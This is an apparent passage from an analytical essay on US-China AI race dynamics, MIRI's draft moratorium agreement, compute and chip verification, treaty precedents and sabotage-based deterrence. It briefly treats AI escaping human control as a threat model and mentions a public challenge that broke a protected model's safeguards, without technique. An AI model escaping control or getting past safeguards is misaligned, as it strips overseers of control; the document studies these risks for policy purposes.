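The pause in their model is also less restrictive than many proposed moratoriums. If both states pause, one of them still wins, but safely. When the states are equal and the winner takes all, a joint pause is therefore worth half as much to each state as a safe victory. Valuing mutual stopping at 50 in the worked example would likewise halve the 9 per cent threshold. The result therefore supports a temporary halt, like the one in *A Narrow Path*, much more strongly than a permanent ban.

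The paper lists other simplifications. Its two states choose once, agree on C, and can't choose to continue with more safety work. The model also ends the race when one side succeeds, although in reality the loser might carry on and build something dangerous of its own. The authors expect that more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

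### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke, who also helped write the comparison of the three strategies, wrote *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) with Futerman. The paper starts from the beliefs of those who support a race. They think superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear power's deterrent. They also assume that governments know this, act rationally and put their own survival first. The paper takes no position on how likely a loss of control is, but argues that anyone who holds these beliefs should expect three dangers from a race.

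One reason to stop is the risk of war. A rival that expected permanent defeat would have reason to attack American data centres before America finished its AI project, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to limit retaliation. Better security would not solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to use force. America could avoid the danger only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or expected to win. But rivals who didn't understand the stakes would give America no reason to race. America probably couldn't hide such large data centres, and if both sides expected to win, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

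A system that can defeat any army is also the most dangerous kind to lose control of. It would give one state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and growth that fast would leave the least time to develop methods of control.

The third danger is that the few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. A project meant to protect American democracy from China could make a coup in the United States much easier.

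Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. (The payoffs in their table describe a different game, apparently because two cells are swapped, but their text is clear.) They think imperfect verification could be enough, since each state would want to stop if it were reasonably sure the other would too.

Their own example shows how a state that cares only about survival might still race. In it, America believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence. If America stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Racing carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and stopping a 20 per cent chance, so America races. An agreement would change that choice if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per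 cent.

### What if winning is worth less?

Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on superintelligence giving the winner a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is very unlikely to free any state from nuclear retaliation, because an attacker could never test a perfect first strike and the defender could use decoys or smuggle weapons into cities. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung also doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

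If Fearon is right, states have less reason to go to war over AI, but also less reason to race. In the worked example, reducing the value of winning to 40 lowers the 9 per cent threshold to under 4 per cent. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, warns that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether Fearon is right. A government might attack to prevent an advantage that could never have existed.

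A harder objection for Katzke and Futerman to answer is that many supporters of racing don't expect total victory. The White House wants growth and a military edge, and a government can pursue both without believing that superintelligence would make it invincible. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But American developers are pursuing that lead and superintelligence with the same models, so stopping work on superintelligence would probably mean giving up some of the lead.

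This overlap also makes it harder to check whether states are complying with an agreement. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors would see too many secrets. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general, but expect a superintelligence project to stand out and be largely separate from the rest of the economy. That expectation was more plausible when they were imagining a new Manhattan Project than it is now that private companies sell access to their frontier models.

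Sarah Kreps objects to slowing down at all. She thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments may misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Her argument depends on openness, but she admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it. Miles Brundage, in another chapter, notes that the leading developers' policies let them relax safeguards if competitors do. In a fast race without openness, governments could misjudge one another and developers could relax their safeguards.

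A government could also prepare for AGI without trying to win the race or slow anyone down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons. Losing the race would then do a state less harm, so it would need less trust before it stopped.

### Who sets the numbers inside a government?

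In both Washington and Beijing, estimates of the chance of catastrophe and the value of winning come out of arguments among people with different interests. Small changes in these estimates can affect a government's decision to stop as much as the danger itself. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time in the worked example.

| Change | Stopping is the best reply to stopping above | Confidence that the rival will stop needed at q = 20% |
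|---|---|---|
| None | q = 9% | 35% |
| Winning is worth 200 instead of 100 | q = 17% | 72% |
| Stopping costs a state 50 | q = 14% | 62% |
| Losing costs 300 instead of 60 | q = 9% | 57% |
| Leaders count only half the cost of catastrophe | q = 17% | 76% |

Developers can influence several of these figures. They know most about q, and *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more. But Mueller points out that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate how much AGI would increase a country's power, because doing so attracts investment. They have also raised the cost of stopping, since a halt would threaten contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars and the share prices that Trump watches.

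Defence and intelligence officials mostly emphasise how bad losing would be, as Jay Clayton did when he warned about the risk of not being first. This does not change the 9 per cent threshold, but it means that officials want much stronger proof of Chinese restraint. Findings from government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can raise or lower q.

Many voters want slower development but also want to stay ahead of China, so they give a government reasons both to stop and to continue. Roussel and colleagues add that American presidents face an election every four years. A president may therefore give more weight to a stock market boom before the vote than to a catastrophe that might come after it.

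Leaders also have personal stakes. A reader of the post observed that superintelligence might let an individual live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Trump is 80 and Xi is 73, and in September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century. A leader who thought winning would be as good as catastrophe would be bad would race alone until q reached 50 per cent. Nobody has shown that either man thinks this way about AI.

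The Chinese Communist Party fears AI that it can't control, which should make catastrophe look worse to China's leaders. But companies such as Alibaba have reason to promote the rewards of superintelligence. Outsiders can't see how the leaders weigh the risk of catastrophe against these rewards.

### When the rivals disagree about the danger

Roussel et al. and Abraham et al. both assume that the two governments hold the same view of the risk. If instead America puts q at 5 per cent, China puts it at 20, and each knows the other's estimate, America would race whatever China did. China would gladly stop if America did, but it races too because it can't expect America to stop. The less worried government has in effect decided for both, leaving America with −31 and China with −184 by their own estimates, when both could have had 0.

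China could offer America a concession if it stops. America gains 45 by racing alone, so a concession worth 50 would change its choice, and China would still do far better than in a race. If America were the more worried side, it could offer China chips in return for stopping. But such bargains reward a government for seeming relaxed about the danger, so one that wants concessions has reason to understate it. A government would instead have reason to emphasize the danger if it only wanted its rival to slow down.

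That makes speeches poor evidence of what leaders believe. Trump calls the warnings a hoax, and Xi says AI must always remain under human control, but either might say so to gain an advantage. Katzke and Futerman suggest that two governments could establish trust largely by showing each other that they are rational. But rational governments can disagree about q, and a worried one will race if it thinks its rival is not worried. A government would be more convincing if it halted a training run at one of its own companies, because a government that saw little danger would be unlikely to accept the loss.

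Bessent expects an exchange of testing methods, which could bring the two estimates closer. But better evidence might lower the higher estimate instead of raising the lower one. If Chinese officials came to share an American estimate of 5 per cent, both countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop would need penalties as well as trust.

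## What would keep a strategy in force once adopted?

Penalties deter cheating only if someone is likely to notice it and able to respond. All three strategies give somebody a reason to cheat, and the people best placed to notice often can't respond. The entries below are inferences from the proposals and the events of 2026.

| Strategy | Who gains by breaking it | Who would notice | Who could respond |
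|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | A developer that skips tests or waiting periods while its rivals keep to them; a government that turns shared safety work into a national project | Embedded evaluators, employees, regulators who receive incident reports | Regulators and courts inside their own borders; rival developers, mostly by dropping their own restraint |
| Strategic advantage | A rival that steals the research or sabotages the project; suppliers and allies that sell to the rival | Intelligence services, export officials, the project's own security staff | The leading government, through prosecution, export controls or force |
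| Global moratorium | A state that trains in secret while others stop; a developer in a country outside the agreement | Inspectors, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Mainly the United States and China, through sanctions, sabotage or force |

### How cooperation turns into a race

Cooperative development can collapse without anyone deciding to end it. Suppose five developers promise not to use each new model for AI research for its first 60 days, and one breaks the promise. It gains up to two months of faster research with every new model. The other four see it pulling ahead, and their policies let them follow. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead, and other leading developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Such a clause makes sense for one company, but when every company has one, a single defector can release all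 the others from their commitments.

Suspicion could have the same effect, because developers can't inspect one another. Embedded evaluators would help if they had similar access at every company. A law would help more, since a regulator could punish the fifth developer, but an American regulator couldn't punish a Chinese developer. If Chinese models closed the gap while American developers waited out their 60 days, the American developers would probably ask Congress to suspend the rule.

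State control is the other way cooperation can become a race. To supervise developers closely, a government needs officials inside the companies, a record of where the chips are, and strong security around the models. With these in place, it needs little more to take over development. China would find it hard to tell whether American officials inside Anthropic were there to inspect safety or to start a national project, and it might speed up its own work as a precaution. Evaluators from other countries could reassure China, but they would also learn the developers' secrets.

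### What MIRI's draft agreement would stop

The most detailed plan for a moratorium is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run it day to day. The agreement's limits depend on how many operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
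|---|---|
| Under 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer declares the run in advance and shares its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing; only approved methods |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, over 10²³ | Banned |

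Training one of today's leading models takes about 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The limit is low because developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do before they train it.

To enforce the limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Private companies could keep their data centres. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to where they are installed. Countries outside the agreement couldn't buy any, which would give them a reason to join. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

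The draft also restricts research, because better methods can produce more capable models with the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over six years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would match one of today's 10²⁷ runs, and they want a halt that could last for decades. They would therefore ban work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

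The research ban would be the hardest part to enforce. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and keep track of their jobs. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely new method without being noticed. American courts might also reject the ban. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such censorship was constitutional.

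### Six months, or a couple of years

The draft covers nearly every country on the expectation that others would catch up in about six months if only the United States halted, and in a couple of years if the United States and China both did. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts America's lead over China at about seven months.

Scher and colleagues estimate only how long others would take to reach today's frontier, and say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take after that. The six-month figure comes from comparing each country's best models in 2025, so it will change as the gap does. The longer figure is much less certain. A third country might need more than two years if it couldn't buy chips, or much less if a developer moved there with its staff and models. It could also start from models that Chinese companies have already published.

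### What could inspectors find?

Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection also date from 2025. The table compares them with how long a hidden site would need to train a model, calculated by assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that chips run at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic.

| H100s or equivalent in one place | Could states find it? | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
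|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, from its size and power use | 3 hours | 4 months |

A site that inspectors might miss could break the limit in under two weeks, but would need decades to train a model on the scale of today's best. A site that could train such a model in a few months is hard to hide. This is encouraging, but only while training methods stay roughly as they are, since every threefold gain in efficiency cuts these training times by two-thirds.

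Inspectors would find it harder to learn what the chips in a declared data centre were doing. They could tell training from ordinary use, because training moves far more data between chips, and they could prevent training by requiring slow cables between the chips. But they might not be able to tell whether a permitted model was answering customers' questions or doing forbidden AI research. In August 2025 the draft described existing models as too weak for this to matter much. METR has since estimated that AI doing AI research accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so the draft probably now needs limits on how people use existing models. It says such limits would be more invasive.

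Chips that report their own use could eventually replace some inspectors. In 2025 Scher and colleagues expected that it would take two to five years to develop a version secure enough to resist a government. Until then, their plan would rely on inspectors at the site, and owners would have to switch off any chips that couldn't be inspected well enough. For secret sites, the plan would rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, and member states would offer the whistleblowers asylum.

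### Who would punish a violation?

Under the draft, a state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then call an inspection, and the accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression.

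This could work against a small country that both superpowers wanted to stop. It is much weaker against the superpowers themselves, because the Council acts only by consensus. The United States or China could veto an inspection of one of its own suspected sites, or a finding that it had cheated. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council vote against it. The draft would be stronger with a similar rule, though the superpowers might then refuse to sign.

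Under the draft agreement, if one superpower discovered the other's secret project and a veto blocked a collective response, it could only retaliate on its own or withdraw. Withdrawal requires 12 months' notice, and a departing state must give up or disable its monitored chips, which neither the United States nor China is likely to do voluntarily. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

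### How should a halt end, and who decides?

A state may refuse to join a halt if it sees no way out of it. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with exact criteria for judging that its purpose had been achieved. Most only set out how an unhappy member can leave. Finke graded several conditions for relaxing limits on AI, and considers accuracy the most important criterion, meaning how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe to develop.

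| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Leaves states free to decide | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One global AI project replaces the competing ones | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety research and in society's defences | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

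Only progress in safety and defences scores high on accuracy as a condition for lifting a halt, but nobody has agreed how much progress is enough. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent some 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have lifted its limits too early. If an agreement relied on counting incidents instead, anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause some.

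Finke would therefore postpone the question. The halt would last five years while a new organisation drew up the conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The member states would decide whether to accept the conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the halt by two years or end it.

This arrangement gives a lot of power to whichever state wants to resume, because it can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the halt to expire. Developers who expected that could spend the five years preparing to race. The MIRI draft has no end date, and its limits change only if the United States and China both agree, so either could keep them in place after the danger had passed. Open-ended limits are safer if superintelligence is as dangerous as the MIRI draft claims, and Finke's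 organisation could be added to that draft. But a state that is unsure about the danger would be more willing to sign Finke's version.

Finke would let members withdraw with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, members would have time to respond. But the clause would also give the other members only four months to react if a superpower left. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

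### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the United States suspected a weapons accident but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. No state has withdrawn from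 the convention, as Finke notes, but the Soviet Union violated it while still a member, so membership by itself is poor evidence of compliance.

Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI developers and their governments could make the same argument against inspections of data centres.

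Frontier AI training is easier to spot than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory, but the motives to cheat on AI are stronger. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal, so it did not lose its military position when the Soviet Union cheated. A state that secretly built superintelligence might gain a permanent lead over every other. Within AI, research on training methods most resembles biological weapons work, because a small group can do it with common equipment. It is also where the MIRI draft depends most on informants.

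### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. It began with a plan to halve the use of CFCs, and governments later tightened it to a complete phase-out. Every member of the UN has joined.

Both companies and countries had reasons to go along with the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986. It could make substitutes, and it preferred a worldwide limit to an American one that didn't apply to foreign competitors. Members also stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. In 1990 richer members set up a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change, and China and India joined within two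 years.

The protocol also survived serious cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

The MIRI draft similarly restricts trade by letting only members buy AI chips. Substitutes are a bigger problem. A refrigerator works with a different gas, but no safe product would do the same job for a developer that wants superintelligence. Existing models and specialised systems are partial substitutes, and Nvidia could still sell chips to run them. That might satisfy some companies, but probably not Anthropic, whose compute contracts only make sense if it keeps growing.

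Cheating on an AI agreement is also harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban, and the damage may be impossible to repair. CFCs mix into the air, where instruments can measure them, and the ozone layer can recover from a few years of illegal production. A secret training run leaves no such trace, and if it produced a system that nobody could control, catching whoever ran it would not undo the damage.

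### Would rivals sabotage a bid for dominance?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rivals would stop any bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to lead Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They reason that a state has as much to fear from a rival that controls superintelligence as from one that loses control of it, so it would disable the rival's project before either could happen. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already exists.

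The attacker would start with spying, then try secret sabotage, perhaps by bribing an insider to corrupt a model's training data. If that failed, it could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. The paper says bombing would probably be unnecessary. Defence would be difficult, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If this is right, no state could keep a strategic advantage long enough to use it.

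Detection is a weak point in the argument. A rival can see a large data centre, but it also needs to know how close the models inside are to giving their owner a decisive lead. From outside, a dangerous project looks much like a growing business, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections and better spying to tell them apart. Barnett and Scher think states can probably watch and damage each other's projects while training takes many thousands of chips, but might lose that ability if training came to need far fewer.

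Secrecy also works against deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, so an attacker could pass off sabotage as an ordinary failure. But a developer that blames a software bug will fix the bug and try again, and an attack its government doesn't know about won't deter that government. To deter anyone, the attacker has to admit the sabotage or threaten it clearly in advance, and both make retaliation more likely.

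The risk of escalation comes partly from timing. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked before retaliating, but a state that fears superintelligence has to strike first, on incomplete evidence, and perhaps within weeks if AI has begun to improve itself quickly. The state it attacks may also have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce the danger by agreeing in advance which actions would provoke which responses and by building data centres far from cities. These measures are sensible, but governments would have to trust each other enough to negotiate them.

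The paper says little about whether people at home would accept this arrangement. An American president can order a secret cyberattack while informing only a few members of Congress, but bombing a data centre in China would risk war with a nuclear power, and many Americans would want Congress to vote first. The government would also have to leave American data centres open to attack, since protecting them would upset the balance. Companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on those data centres would object strongly. The United States accepted a similar vulnerability in a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences, but it withdrew in 2002.

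There is no public sign that China has sabotaged an American training run to prevent superintelligence, although American companies openly say they are trying to build it. China may have done so secretly, or may not think the companies are close. Either way, the threat of sabotage hasn't stopped the companies. It may be more useful in support of a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will break any treaty that has no force behind it, and the MIRI draft relies on the same attacks as a last resort. A state that feared sabotage would also have a reason to admit inspectors, who could show its rival that there was nothing to attack.

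### Is half a moratorium worse than none?

One contributor to the 2024 comparison of the three strategies argued that a partly successful moratorium would be the worst outcome if alignment is achievable, because careful developers could lose their lead to careless ones. This argument depends on the moratorium restraining careful developers more than careless ones.

The claim applies to an American pause that no one else joins. MIRI estimates that the United States would have lost its lead after six months. The pause could still bring benefits such as better tests or stronger security, and losing the lead matters less if American developers wouldn't have used it for safety. If alignment is too hard for any of them to solve in time, the lead was worth very little and even a short delay helps.

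The claim is weaker for a pact that binds the United States and China but lets other countries continue development. Neither superpower would lose ground to the other. Both would keep their chips and existing models, so if a third country approached the frontier, they could resume development or work together to stop that country. By then they would have gained up to two years and practice in inspecting each other.

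The worst case is an agreement to halt research that one superpower keeps and the other secretly breaks, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The honest side would stop its research and might not learn of the other's until too late. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may have to choose between tolerating that risk and abandoning the agreement. The risk is a good reason not to start a halt before inspectors are ready, but a poor reason to oppose building the means of inspection, which would be useful even if the halt never came.

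### Which moves can states take back?

A government can tighten or loosen cooperative rules fairly easily. If it raises a safety threshold too far, it can lower the threshold again, and developers will still have their staff and chips. Moving from cooperation to a moratorium is also reversible at first, but becomes harder to reverse as researchers find other work and companies that counted on growth go bankrupt.

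A bid for strategic advantage is much harder to undo. A government that cancels its own project can't make its rivals cancel theirs, or easily show them that it hasn't kept a secret one. States have sometimes pulled back after a serious scare, as the nuclear powers did when they agreed to limit testing after the Cuban missile crisis. Barnett and Scher hope that mutual threats of sabotage could lead to an agreement with inspections, but they consider how to reach one an open question.

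Under the MIRI draft, a state could physically leave a moratorium and join a race with ease, because the chips would still exist. The draft discourages this by leaving a state that withdraws open to attack if it resumes dangerous work. It also mentions stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Neither could then leave and race on its existing chips unless the other let it, but each would have to trust the other not to use the switch in an unrelated quarrel.

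States can't undo the training of a dangerous model once someone has copied it or it has escaped. Finke therefore expects members to raise the computing limit in steps instead of abolishing it at once. After each step, they could test the new models before deciding on the next. Each step would still be risky, because earlier tests might give no warning of the first model that humans can't control.
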